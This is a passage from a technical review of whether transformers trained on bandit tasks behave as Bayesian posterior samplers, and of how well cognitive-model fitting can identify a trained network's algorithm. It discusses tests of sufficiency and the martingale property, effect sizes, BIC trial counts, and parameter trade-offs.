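Over 200 test bandits, Lee and colleagues' student matched Thompson sampling both when choosing from fixed records and when exploring on its own. They also trained a student on linear bandits, in which the arms' average payoffs all depend on a few shared hidden numbers. The training records came from a version of Thompson sampling that doesn't use this structure. The student clearly outperformed that version and came close to an algorithm that is given the structure. The posterior account predicts this, since the ideal output depends on the distribution of tasks and not on how well the algorithm that collected the records performs.

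Lin and colleagues made a more telling comparison in a five-armed bandit with payoffs of 0 or 1. Over 200 trials, their student's regret aligned with that of Thompson sampling, while UCB had lower regret than either. If training had merely made the student good at bandits, there would be no reason to expect its regret to match that of the weaker algorithm.

But we cannot identify a choice rule from regret, and the Thompson sampling baseline is inexact. Lee and colleagues drew the average payoffs from a uniform distribution, but their Thompson sampler assumed a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If one arm is known to pay 0.9 on average and a second arm is untried, the second is better with probability 0.10 under the uniform distribution and 0.083 under the Gaussian. A perfect DPT student would therefore differ from this baseline by 0.017 in total variation distance on that history.

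### Two conditions that every posterior sampler meets

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested the choice probabilities themselves. Their definition of a posterior sampler allows any prior over tasks and any fixed rule for acting once the sampler has drawn a task. They derived two conditions that every such sampler must meet.

The first concerns sufficient statistics, which summarize a record without losing any information about the task. When payoffs are 0 or 1, these are the number of tries and the total payoff for each arm. A win and then a loss on arm A must therefore lead to the same choice probabilities as a loss and then a win. In the two-armed example, both orders give A a probability of 1/2, whereas a delta rule would value A differently depending on the order. With Gaussian payoffs and a known noise level, the number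 of tries and the total payoff are again sufficient, so payoffs of 0.4 and 0.6 must have the same effect as 0.5 and 0.5.

This condition depends on what the agent assumes about payoffs. A Bayesian who believed that the arms drift over time would give more weight to recent payoffs, and one who didn't know the noise level would learn about it from their spread. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for DPT, but argue that two of its variants meet the assumption by construction because their payoff predictions have a Gaussian form. That argument seems insufficient, since a Bayesian tracking a drifting arm can also make Gaussian predictions. A better reason is that the arms in the training tasks never drift and their noise level never changes, so an ideal student would ignore both the order and spread of payoffs.

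The second condition is the martingale property, which says that an agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. After the win on A, the chance that A is better is 2/3. Suppose the agent imagines trying A again. By its own beliefs it wins with probability 2/3, which would raise that chance to 3/4, and loses with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 1/2. The average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

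which is where it started. The same holds if it imagines trying B, and after any number of imagined trials.

### The tests and their results

A standard DPT student does not predict payoffs, so it cannot generate a continuation. Chen and colleagues built two variants that can. DPT′ predicts the best arm and a payoff from that arm. GDPT predicts the next choice and payoff in histories of Thompson sampling, so it is algorithm distillation with payoff prediction added. All three models have four layers and the same small width as the original. Chen and colleagues trained each on five-armed bandits with Gaussian payoffs, five-armed bandits with payoffs of 0 or 1 (Bernoulli bandits), and ten-armed linear bandits.

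For the first condition, they took 5,000 new tasks with one history each and altered every history without changing its sufficient statistic. One change sorted the trials from lowest to highest payoff. The other, which they did not use with payoffs of 0 or 1, replaced each payoff with the arm's average plus fresh noise, adjusted to preserve the arm's total. They then tested whether the average change in each arm's probability was zero, using histories of up to 500 trials that were either fixed records or produced by the student itself. All 168 tests across the three students rejected the condition at the 5% level.

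For the second condition, they fixed a starting history, had the student generate 5,000 continuations of it, and tested whether the average choice probabilities had changed. DPT′ failed all 80 tests and GDPT failed 78. GDPT's two passes were both in Bernoulli bandits with starting histories it had generated itself: a 50-trial history continued for 100 trials (p = 0.099) and a 100-trial history continued for 400 (p = 0.094).

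GDPT's regret in Gaussian bandits still closely followed Thompson sampling's. The quality of its choices from fixed records did too, and DPT′ also came close on that measure. The TV between their choice probabilities and Thompson sampling's remained above zero, so good performance doesn't show that a student is a posterior sampler. But any real network would have a TV above zero, so we can't conclude much from this without knowing how large it is.

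### How large are the violations?

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, but a p-value mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data. The test statistic is 5,000 times a squared effect size $D$, so the published p-values can be converted back. $D$ is the average change in choice probabilities divided by its standard deviation across histories, for whichever combination of arms makes this ratio largest. For the standard DPT student, the conversion gives these ranges across history lengths:

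| Bandit | Sorted, fixed records | Sorted, own histories | Payoffs replaced, fixed records | Payoffs replaced, own histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.32–0.41 | 0.46–0.51 | 0.46 or more | 0.53 or more |
| Bernoulli | 0.36–0.44 | 0.27–0.42 | – | – |
| Linear | 0.14–0.30 | 0.16–0.29 | 0.10–0.22 | 0.08–0.20 |

With five arms, any effect above about 0.044 counts as a rejection. An effect of 0.32 gives a p-value of about 0.03 with 100 histories and $10^{-112}$ with 5,000. Most of these effects are well above the threshold, so they are not artefacts of a huge sample, but they don't measure how far the choice probabilities moved. $D = 0.32$ means an average shift of 0.003 if the changes have a standard deviation of 0.01 across histories, and 0.03 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

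Wu and colleagues measured a shift directly in a different task, in which a transformer gives up reward to see noisy clues about a hidden target and then guesses the target. When they reordered the clues without changing the posterior, the choice probabilities moved by an average total variation distance of 0.014. This number may not carry over to DPT, because they had trained their transformer on rewards and its histories held only a handful of clues.

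Averaging can also hide order effects. In the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, all arms have the same distribution of payoffs, and the random collector treats them alike. Any agent that also treats the arms alike chooses each of the five with an average probability of 1/5, both before and after sorting, so its average change is zero. A delta rule with softmax would therefore pass this test, even though it depends on order in every history. Rejections in these two bandits show that the student favors some arms by their label and that changing the order alters this bias. This rules out exact posterior sampling but doesn't measure how strongly the student responds to order. The linear bandits don't have this symmetry, because each arm has its own fixed features, and the effects there are smaller but still clear. Computing the TV for each history before averaging would avoid the problem in every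 bandit.

The changed histories are also unlike anything in the student's training data. The chance that 50 different payoffs in random order are sorted is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{64}$. The replacement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 of the training payoffs. An exact posterior sampler would pass regardless, but the student wasn't trained on such histories and won't produce them when it plays, so its behavior on them is weak evidence about the choices a researcher would later fit.

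Chen and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to order was the main cause of the violations. They rebuilt DPT and DPT′ for the Gaussian bandits without position information, let every trial attend to every other, and averaged the results, so that order could have no effect. Lee and colleagues had partly removed the effect of order in the original students by omitting position information and shuffling the records. The rebuilt students passed the sorting test by design but still failed every replacement and martingale test, so Chen and colleagues conclude that order is not the main cause.

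The effect sizes are less consistent. On the student's own histories, the replacement effect for DPT fell from at least 0.53 to between 0.20 and 0.29. On fixed records of 50 trials, the effect for DPT′ rose from 0.13 to 0.47. The replacement test also changes the spread of the payoffs, which an order-blind network can easily detect. If a network averages any curved function of the payoffs, such as their squares, the larger noise changes that average even when the mean payoff stays the same.

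The martingale results for DPT′ deserve little weight, because a perfect DPT′ would fail the tests too. It learns to predict an arm's payoff given that the arm is best, which is higher than the arm's expected payoff. After the win on A, its imagined payoffs would be wins with probability 0.75 on either arm, instead of 0.67 on A and 0.5 on B. One imagined trial then moves the average probability of A from 0.667 to 0.653, and the tests ran for 50 to 450 trials.

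GDPT learns from ordinary payoffs and doesn't have this fault. It came closest to passing on the Bernoulli bandit, which is also its cleanest case because its Thompson-sampling teacher can use the true prior exactly. For its own starting histories of 50 trials, all five effect sizes were between about 0.04 and 0.05. Four of these five tests rejected the martingale condition at the 5% level, but none would after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 tests in that group. With a starting history of 400 trials, the effect size was at least 0.53. Part of this rise may occur because beliefs hardly move after 400 trials, which makes the effect size's denominator small and even a slight drift large by comparison. Each martingale test also used a single starting history, so its 5,000 continuations don't show whether the result holds for other histories.

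### What "known" can mean for such a student

The target of decision pretraining is known exactly. A network trained to earn reward can have several equally good policies to settle on, which is why *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* compared rewards and not choice probabilities in its bandits. Cross-entropy on best-arm labels has only one best answer for each history that can occur in training. In a Bernoulli bandit, a computer can work it out with a single integral,

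$$P(a \text{ is best} \mid D) = \int_0^1 f_a(x) \prod_{b \neq a} F_b(x)\,dx$$

where $f_a$ is the posterior density of arm $a$'s payoff probability and $F_b(x)$ is the posterior probability that arm $b$'s is below $x$. A researcher can therefore measure a student's error on any history, without the sampling noise or approximate prior of a Thompson-sampling baseline.

We know the student only to within that error, which larger networks can probably reduce. In a statistical estimation task, *Universal priors* (2026) found that a pretrained transformer came very close to the exact Bayes estimator on its training distribution. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) measured how many more bits per symbol transformers needed than an exact Bayesian predictor. For sources with a hidden encoding, the gap after 1,024 symbols was about 0.1 bits with two layers and 0.002 with eight. By Pinsker's inequality,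 even a gap of 0.002 bits allows an average TV of nearly 0.03.

An error of that size is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when fitting cognitive models because small errors add up over trials. Suppose a student's choice probabilities differ from exact posterior sampling by an average of 0.001 nats per choice (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood, about 1.44 bits), which corresponds to a TV of at most 0.022. Over a million choices, the posterior sampler's log-likelihood would be about 1,000 nats lower than that of the student's own probabilities. BIC's penalty for an extra parameter is only 6.9 nats at that sample size, so a rival model that used one extra parameter to make up a few percent of the difference would have the better BIC. It might also describe this network better. It would therefore be a mistake to call the result a recovery failure unless the researcher had first measured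 the student's own probabilities on the histories being fitted.

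## How would one test whether fitting recovers the algorithm?

A comparison can select the wrong model for a student either because the student failed to learn its teacher's rule or because it learned the rule and the fitting went wrong. The winning model alone doesn't show which happened, so the researcher has to measure how much the student differs from its teacher and also fit the teacher's own choices.

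### Running the test

The researcher could start with four teacher algorithms: a delta rule with softmax, UCB, Thompson sampling and Q-learning. The first three can play an ordinary bandit task. Q-learning needs a task with several states, because with one state and no weight on future rewards it is the same as the delta rule. Each teacher plays many randomly drawn tasks. The researcher then trains several student transformers on that teacher's complete histories, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and data order.

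Some student transformers could learn Thompson sampling from its own choices and others from best-arm labels. Lin and colleagues treat these two methods, algorithm distillation and decision pretraining, as one scheme in which one algorithm produces the histories and another supplies the actions to predict. The ideal student is the same in both cases, so if fitting gives different answers for the two groups, it is picking up traces of the training.

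The researcher then measures each student's total variation (TV) distance from its teacher, lets the student play new tasks in a closed loop, and fits the same set of candidate models to every run. The set contains the teachers' rules and psychology's usual competitors, such as random responding, win-stay-lose-shift and the choice kernel. The results form a confusion matrix, with trained networks in place of hand-written programs. Each row is a teacher, each column is a candidate, and each cell gives the share of that teacher's runs that the candidate won.

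Each seed should also have its own row. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* reports averages over ten trained networks, which is reasonable for showing typical behavior but could hide a few networks that learned a different rule. With five students and 100 runs each, the sample is still five networks, because more runs only make the description of each network more precise.

UCB needs an adjustment before it can be a candidate. Standard UCB always picks a single arm and gives the others zero probability, so a single departure by the student makes the likelihood of the whole run zero. A student with an average TV of 0.01 from such a teacher departs from it about once in 100 choices. If departures are independent and equally likely on every trial, about 87% of 200-trial runs contain at least one, and fitting would reject the true rule in all of those runs. A softmax over UCB's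 scores, in both the teacher and the candidate, avoids this problem.

Finally, the winning model should play the task by itself. Scoring a model on recorded choices gives it the student's actual history at every trial, which can hide a serious fault. Wilson and Collins describe a reinforcement learner playing a task in which the good and bad arms swapped. A model that only repeats earlier choices predicted the learner better than win-stay-lose-shift did, because the learner often repeated its choices. When the repeating model played alone, its choices did not depend on rewards, and it never adapted to the reversal.

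The closest published studies each cover only part of this test. In *Transformers in the Dark*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the traces of six algorithms that search a hidden tree with noisy feedback, then compared every student with every algorithm. On six measures of performance, most students were closest to their own teacher. Students of the algorithms that pick directly among all unvisited nodes also matched their teachers' choice probabilities well. Students of the algorithms that walk down the tree from the root diverged much more in their choice probabilities, which a comparison of performance alone would have missed because their performance matched. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the traces omit the path the teacher took to each node.

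Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) did the fitting half of the test in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They used reward to train transformers from scratch on two-armed bandits, then fitted variants of the delta rule to the transformers' behavior. The fitted learning rates were higher for better-than-expected payoffs than for worse ones, which the researchers interpreted as a finding about how the transformers learn. They could not check this interpretation against a known rule, because the transformers had not been trained to follow one. Recovery studies with a known answer still mostly use hand-written models. For example, *auto-psych* (2026) tests an automated model-discovery system on data simulated from cognitive models that the system did not start with.

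### Separating distillation error from fitting error

The researcher can compute the teacher's and the student's choice probabilities on any history, including histories that the other one produced. This makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

| Whose histories | Whose choices | If a wrong model first wins here |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Teacher's | The task or the comparison cannot identify even the teacher |
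| Student's | Teacher's | The student's runs contain too few informative histories |
| Student's | Student's | The student's choices differ from the teacher's in a way that matters |

For the middle row, the researcher follows the student's run and, at each trial, samples a choice from the teacher's probabilities and scores that choice. The run then continues with the student's choice.

In the last row, the winning model may describe the student correctly even if it isn't the teacher's algorithm. The researcher can check this by comparing the student's probabilities with those of the winning model and the teacher on histories not used in the fitting. If the student is closer to the winning model, the comparison worked and the distillation failed, but if it is closer to the teacher, the fitting went wrong, perhaps because there were too few trials.

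### How many trials does the right model need?

Suppose the wrong model has one parameter fewer than the right one, and its log-likelihood is worse by an average of $d$ nats per choice. After $T$ choices, the right model is ahead by about $dT$. The BIC penalty for its extra parameter is worth half the logarithm of $T$ on the same scale, so the right model wins on average once

$$dT > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln T$$

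At $d = 0.005$, this takes about 650 trials. A model incurs a loss of 0.005 nats when it predicts an arm with probability 0.55 and the true probability is 0.50.

| Loss per choice (nats) | Prediction when the truth is 0.50 | Trials to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 280 |
| 0.005 | 0.55 | 650 |
| 0.001 | 0.52 | 4,200 |

At the break-even point, the right model wins only about half the time, because the choices are random draws. For small differences between the models, the variance of the accumulated lead is about twice its mean. After 650 trials at 0.005 nats per trial, the lead averages 3.2 nats with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If the wrong model is a special case of the right one, the right model needs about 1,900 trials to win 95% of runs.

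Random choices also make the models harder to tell apart. Suppose the agent picks at random on half its trials, and both models allow for this. The two probabilities in the example become 0.50 and 0.525, the loss falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, and the break-even point rises from 650 trials to about 3,200. Ostwald and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulated bandit learners. When the noise in the learners' choices was above 0.4 (they tested values up to 0.5), a simpler model best explained the data from their richer model, whatever the richer model's learning parameter.

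If distillation error leaves the student slightly closer to the wrong model than to the teacher's own rule, $d$ is negative, and adding trials makes the comparison more certain to select the wrong model.

### Sampled choices and exact probabilities

Psychologists have only the choices a person made. With a small student, the researcher can replace the score of the sampled choice by its average over all the choices the student might have made:

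$$\sum_a P_{\text{student}}(a \mid h)\,\ln P_{\text{model}}(a \mid h)$$

Suppose the student picks arm A with probability 0.70 and a fitted model predicts 0.65. The model's log-likelihood is 0.074 nats worse than the student's when the student picks A and 0.154 nats better when it picks B. On average, the model does 0.0056 nats worse, which the formula gives directly. Estimating this average to within 10% from sampled choices would take about 35,000 draws at this one history.

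Exact probabilities also show how good a fit could possibly be. Wilson and Collins warn that the average likelihood per choice is hard to interpret because nobody knows how predictable the agent is. In one of their simulations, a model predicted an agent that used a different rule better than one that used the model's own rule, because the agent with the different rule made less noisy choices. With exact probabilities, the student's own average log-likelihood is the upper limit, and a candidate's distance below it measures misfit separately from the randomness in the student's choices.

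BIC is no longer the right criterion when models are fitted to exact probabilities, because its penalty guards against fitting sampling noise, which exact probabilities don't have. Without a penalty, a richer model that includes the simpler one as a special case cannot do worse on the histories used for fitting, and may do better by only a millionth of a nat. It is better to score the models on new histories and report the size of the loss as well as which model scored best.

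The test should use both sampled choices and exact choice probabilities. Fitting to sampled choices shows what a psychologist would conclude from a run of realistic length, and fitting to exact probabilities shows what they would conclude with unlimited data from the same histories. Neither can distinguish two candidate models that make the same predictions for every history in the data.

### Choosing histories on which the candidates disagree

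Consider a student that has tried arm A four times and arm B twice, where B paid 1 and then 0. Let the delta rule start at zero with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2, and let Thompson sampling start with all payoff probabilities equally likely. The rules give these probabilities of choosing A next:

| A's payoffs in order | Delta rule | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
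| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both arms have given a reward half the time, so Thompson sampling chooses each with equal probability and UCB picks the less-tried arm. The delta rule differs from Thompson sampling by 0.23 in the first row and only 0.03 in the second, so a researcher who can choose the histories would use the first.

Free parameters make this harder. With an inverse temperature of zero, the delta rule also gives 0.50 in both rows, so these two histories cannot rule out every delta rule. Adding a third history, a single win on A, solves the problem. For any delta rule that starts at zero, A's lead over B is the learning rate $\alpha$ both after this single win and in the first row of the table, so the rule chooses A equally often in both cases. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.67 after the single win and 0.50 in the first row.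 Whatever its parameters, the delta rule misses at least one of these probabilities by 0.08 or more.

A researcher can make such checks before running any network. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026), an audit of tests for language-model reasoning, does this for seven known policies by going through every input. All seven were indistinguishable on one input, six inputs separated them into five groups, and only the full set of 36 separated all seven.

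Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a condition for naming the nearest candidate. They define the distance between two policies as their average TV over a fixed, weighted set of histories. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between any two candidates, and let $\varepsilon$ be the student's distance from one of them. That candidate is the only nearest one if

$$\Delta > 2\varepsilon$$

This is because every other candidate is at least $\Delta$ from this one, so it is at least $\Delta - \varepsilon$ from the student, which is more than $\varepsilon$. If each measured distance could be off by up to $\zeta$, the condition becomes $\Delta > 2\varepsilon + 2\zeta$. The candidates here are fixed policies. To apply the condition to cognitive models from psychology, a researcher would have to let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance over all the parameter values those models allow.

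### Planners and one-step rules in a tool-selection task

Wu and colleagues applied the method to transformers they had trained on rewards, without a teacher. The agent has to identify a hidden target from four possibilities. It can call six tools, each of which returns one of three noisy outcomes. The prompt gives the starting probability of each target and the accuracy and cost of each tool. The agent may answer at any time, but the number of calls and their total cost are both limited. Only a correct answer earns a reward, which shrinks as the total cost of the calls grows.

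One main candidate, full Bayesian planning, works backward through every possible sequence of calls and outcomes and is optimal for this task. The other, the knowledge gradient, is a one-step rule that values each call as if the agent had to answer immediately afterwards. Both update their beliefs the same way and differ only in how they choose.

The one-step rule and the full planner can choose different first tools, as a simplified case without costs shows. Four equally likely targets form two pairs. One tool identifies the correct pair 90% of the time. A second tool tells the two members of the first pair apart perfectly but answers at random if the target is in the second pair, and a third does the same for the second pair. After one call, the best guess is right with probability 0.45 using the pair-finding tool and 0.50 using either member-finding tool, so the one-step rule starts with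 a member-finding tool. With two calls, using the pair-finding tool and then the matching member-finding tool gives 0.90, while starting with a member-finding tool gives at most 0.675, so the full planner starts with the pair-finding tool.

In the actual task, the two candidates' first choices differed by a TV of more than 0.05 on 96.9% of 256 generated problems, but their average returns were fairly close, at 0.770 for the planner and 0.716 for the one-step rule. Before examining the students, Wu and colleagues selected 1,024 histories for comparing them with the candidates. On each history, the two candidates have different best actions, and each prefers its own by a clear margin.

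| Training | Agrees with full planner | Agrees with one-step rule | Agrees with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Scores for immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Step-by-step scores that preserve the best actions | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

The students in the last row are a control. They also received a score after every step, but the scores were designed so that maximizing their total leads to the same best actions as maximizing the final outcome. These students behaved like the planner, so frequent feedback alone does not produce the one-step pattern. A linear readout of the Bayesian beliefs from the students' internal activity was about equally accurate for outcome-trained and progress-trained students, which suggests that they differ mainly in how they use similar beliefs. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between the two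 kinds of training in a pretrained language model.

Wu and colleagues also changed the prompt directly. Raising the number of remaining calls from two to four, with the evidence and the currently allowed actions unchanged, should change a planner's choices but not those of a one-step rule. It moved the full planner's choice probabilities by an average TV of 0.204, the outcome-trained students' by 0.187 and the progress-trained students' by 0.021. Raising the remaining budget from two to four moved them by 0.173, 0.161 and 0.018, respectively. The progress-trained students' small shifts are close to the 0.016 measured when only the order of the evidence changed, so they may be general imprecision. The outcome-trained students' larger shifts are stronger evidence than agreement with a named candidate, because they count against every rule that ignores the future, including rules not on the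 list of candidates.

### Was the nearest candidate well separated?

For their full comparison, Wu and colleagues used a larger set of 4,096 histories and added two candidates, one that picks the call that most reduces uncertainty and one that fixes its sequence of calls in advance. They kept only histories on which at least one pair of candidates differed by a TV of 0.10 or more. Another pair could still be nearly identical across the whole set, and they say that the set does not guarantee that their condition holds.

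The published distances allow a partial check. If a student is 0.038 from one candidate and 0.142 from another, then by the triangle inequality those two candidates are at least 0.104 apart. The same calculation with the average distances for all the student groups shows that every pair of the four candidates is at least 0.104 apart. The outcome-trained students were on average 0.043 from the planner, and the progress-trained students were on average 0.047 from the one-step rule. Twice either distance is less than 0.104, so the condition holds for a student at the average distance, though perhaps not for every seed.

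Whether the condition holds becomes uncertain once the candidates include a planner that looks only two calls ahead, which Wu and colleagues also tested. By the same reasoning, this planner is between 0.057 and 0.093 from the full planner, and the condition requires a separation of more than 0.086 for the outcome-trained students. These students were still closer to the full planner (0.043) than to the two-call planner (0.081), but the condition can't guarantee that ranking.

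A further experiment shows that the closest match depends on which candidate algorithms are on the list. Wu and colleagues varied how much a later progress score counts toward an earlier action, from not at all to fully, and the students moved from the one-step rule toward the full planner. At a weight of 0.70 per step, the average student was 0.118 from the one-step rule, 0.128 from the full planner and 0.077 from the two-call planner. The two-call planner was therefore the closest match, but with only the original four candidates it would have been the one-step rule. The training did not limit the students to two calls. The weight only discounts later scores, and Wu and colleagues note that it does not set an exact depth of planning. At a weight of 0.90, three of the five students were closest to the full planner and two to the two-call planner.

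The method therefore finds the nearest candidate on the list for the chosen histories and their weights. The distance itself is a useful warning, because 0.077 is about twice the 0.038 that separated the students from the one-step rule when later scores did not count. A researcher would miss this warning by looking only at the winner's name or at BIC scores, which only rank the candidates.

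## How well do fits recover an algorithm that is among the candidates?

Fitting should work best when the student has learned its teacher's rule exactly and that rule is among the candidates. Nearly all the evidence on this case comes from psychologists who simulated choices from their own equations. It suggests that fitting identifies the right equation fairly well when the choices are not too noisy, but recovers the parameters much less reliably, especially the learning rate.

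### Why the learning rate and the inverse temperature trade off

After $m$ tries of an arm with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_m$, a delta rule that starts at zero gives the arm the value

$$Q = \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1-\alpha)^{m-j}\, r_j$$

While $\alpha m$ is well below 1, every factor $(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$ is close to 1, so the value is roughly $\alpha$ times the arm's total payoff $R$. With two arms, the softmax rule then gives

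$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) \approx \alpha\beta\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Early choices therefore depend almost entirely on the product $\alpha\beta$. Compare two agents with the same product, 0.2, after a run of wins on arm A:

| Wins in a row on A | Probability of A, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 4$ | Probability of A, $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
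| 20 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The product determines how fast the preference for A grows at first, and $\beta$ alone determines where it stops. At histories of five wins, the true agent needs about 2,600 choices to gain an average lead of 2 nats over the other one, compared with about 73 at histories of 20 wins. A task that keeps restarting with new arms before the values settle will therefore identify the product but leave both parameters uncertain.

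*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reports that, in a deterministic task, the learning rate and the softmax parameter were too strongly anti-correlated to estimate independently. The researchers therefore fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for all participants, and they checked with six rates between 0.01 and 0.20 that this choice did not affect their model comparison. Parameter recovery then looked almost perfect, with every correlation above 0.99, but it covered only the free parameters.

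The inverse temperature $\beta$ also depends on the units of reward. *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020) considers an agent that registers a payoff $r$ internally as $\gamma r$. All the agent's values are then $\gamma$ times larger, and its choices depend on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ only through their product. (The paper calls the identifiable quantity a ratio, but its learning rule gives the product.) No amount of data can distinguish an agent that cares twice as much about points from one whose inverse temperature is twice as high. The learning rate doesn't have this problem, because changing the reward scale doesn't affect it.

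Some researchers apply the free scale parameter to the reward instead of to the choice rule. In the simulations in *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, models of this kind were generally easier to recover. However, with a single scale parameter and starting values of zero, the two forms give identical choice probabilities, so moving the parameter cannot add information about the learner. Any gain must come from an easier search, prior assumptions about the parameters, or other differences between the models. The same simulations suggest that using separate learning rates for wins and losses makes recovery especially poor. But *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports good recovery of both rates from a single block of trials, except when the inverse temperature was very low. Its task varied the noise and volatility of wins and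 losses separately, which probably made the two rates easier to tell apart.

More trials help some parameters far more than others. In a task where a first choice leads to a second, *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* reports that true and recovered learning rates for the second choice correlated at 0.95 with 200 trials. For the first choice, the correlation was 0.54 with 200 trials, 0.68 with 1,000 and 0.92 with 5,000.

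A fit can also recover the values accurately without recovering the parameters. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) estimates the values first and the parameters afterwards, and notes that many researchers mainly want the values. In two-armed tasks, this method estimated the values about as accurately as the methods it was compared against. Accurate values are not enough to identify an algorithm, because the learning rate determines what the agent would do after histories unlike those in the data.

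### A teacher that chooses at random on a fixed share of trials

Wu and colleagues' Q-learning teacher was epsilon-greedy, choosing randomly on 10% of its steps. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms explore this way, but psychologists usually fit a softmax. A candidate model with the right learning rule can therefore still give misleading parameters.

With two arms, such a teacher chooses the better-looking one with probability 0.95, however much their values differ. Under softmax, this probability rises with the gap, so reaching 0.95 requires $\beta = 29$ when the values differ by 0.1 and $\beta = 4.9$ when they differ by 0.6. If both gaps occur equally often, the likelihood is highest at about $\beta = 8.2$. The fitted model then predicts the better-looking arm with probability 0.69 at the small gap and 0.99 at the large one, instead of 0.95 at both. It describes an agent that explores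 more when the options look similar, which this teacher does not do.

The average loss is 0.13 nats per choice, so a candidate with the correct choice rule would fit clearly better within a few dozen trials. Without such a candidate, the estimate of 8.2 does not look suspicious. The few random choices at large gaps affect this estimate disproportionately, because each adds 4.9 nats to the negative log-likelihood under the fitted softmax, compared with 3.0 under the true rule.

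The learning rate is free too, and changing it changes the gaps, so part of the error can end up there. Wilson and Collins demonstrated a similar spillover. Wilson and Collins simulated delta-rule learners with an extra preference for the left arm, playing ten bandits of 50 trials each. Fits that left out the preference recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature poorly, and adding it to the fitted model greatly improved both. For random choices, the equivalent repair is a choice rule that contains both kinds of noise:

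$$P(k) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(k)}}{\sum_i e^{\beta Q(i)}} + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of arms. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary softmax, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes the teacher's rule. It costs one more parameter.

### When the choices hide the learning rate

Fitting with the correct choice rule does not guarantee recovering the correct learning rate either. Ostwald and colleagues simulated a delta-rule agent on their mirrored bandit, in which one arm gives a reward with probability $s$ and the other with probability $1-s$. The agent selects the higher-valued arm but, with probability $\tau$, presses the other button. They crossed nine learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9 with nine noise levels $\tau$ from 0 to 0.5. For each combination, they simulated 60 participants with ten blocks of 30 trials, then fitted the same model.

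The fits recovered the noise level well throughout. They recovered the learning rate adequately only when the true rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 and the noise was below 0.4. When the true rate was above 0.5, the average estimate depended mostly on the noise and hardly changed with the rate. For example, agents with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 got about the same estimate if their noise levels were equal.

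The flat part arises because every learning rate $\lambda$ from 0.5 upwards gives exactly the same choices. Since the arms mirror each other, the agent needs only one estimate, the probability that the right-hand arm wins, and it counts a loss on the left as evidence for the right. The new estimate is $\lambda$ times the latest evidence (1 or 0) plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the old estimate. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more and the latest evidence favours the right, the new estimate is above 0.5 whatever came before, so the agent selects the right. The same holds for the left, so the agent always stays after a win and switches after a loss. Neither more trials nor exact choice probabilities can tell these learning rates apart.

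If the candidates included noisy win-stay-lose-shift, BIC would select it over the true delta rule, because the two have the same likelihood after the first trial of each block and the delta rule has one more parameter. A confusion matrix would show this as an error, although the two models are the same policy at these learning rates. The same ambiguity affects human data. The delta rule was the best model for 16 of Ostwald and colleagues' 60 participants, with estimated learning rates from 0.10 to 0.67, and the highest of these are in the range where the task cannot distinguish one rate from another.

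### Recovering a mixture of reward learning and habit

The most detailed recent evidence is in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, by Hanbo Xie. Xie simulated participants whose choices mix learning from rewards with a habit that ignores rewards. A weight $w$ controls the mixture in seven steps, from 0 (habit only) to 1 (rewards only).

In the restless task, four arms have average payoffs that drift over 200 trials, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants estimate each arm's value with a delta rule, and their learning rates average 0.25. To score an arm, they subtract the average value of the four arms from its value, divide by 14.8 and multiply by $w$. The arm chosen last also gets a habit term of size $1-w$, which is positive for about half the participants, who tend to repeat, and negative for the rest, who tend to switch. All participants take the highest-scoring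 arm 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise. In the spatial task, participants make 20 choices on each of eight 5 × 5 grids. Neighbouring squares have similar payoffs, so the reward part of the algorithm generalizes from one square to those nearby. The habit part favours squares close to the last choice. In this task, $w$ directly mixes the choice probabilities from the two parts.

To test recovery in the restless task, Xie fitted the correct equation to the first 150 choices of 250 participants at each weight. Xie fixed the noise level and reward scale at their correct values and tried every combination of the learning rate, the weight and the sign of the habit on a grid. Even so, several combinations tied exactly for the best fit in 85.2% to 97.2% of participants, depending on the condition. These ties arise because the choice probabilities depend only on which arm has the highest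 score, and a small parameter change often leaves that arm the same on all 150 trials.

The range of nearly tied weights is more informative than the ties alone, which would be harmless if the tied values were always close together. The middle column below gives Xie's average range among fits within 1 nat of the best. The last column, which follows from the scoring equation, gives the lead in value another arm needs before a participant with the repeating habit will deliberately switch to it.

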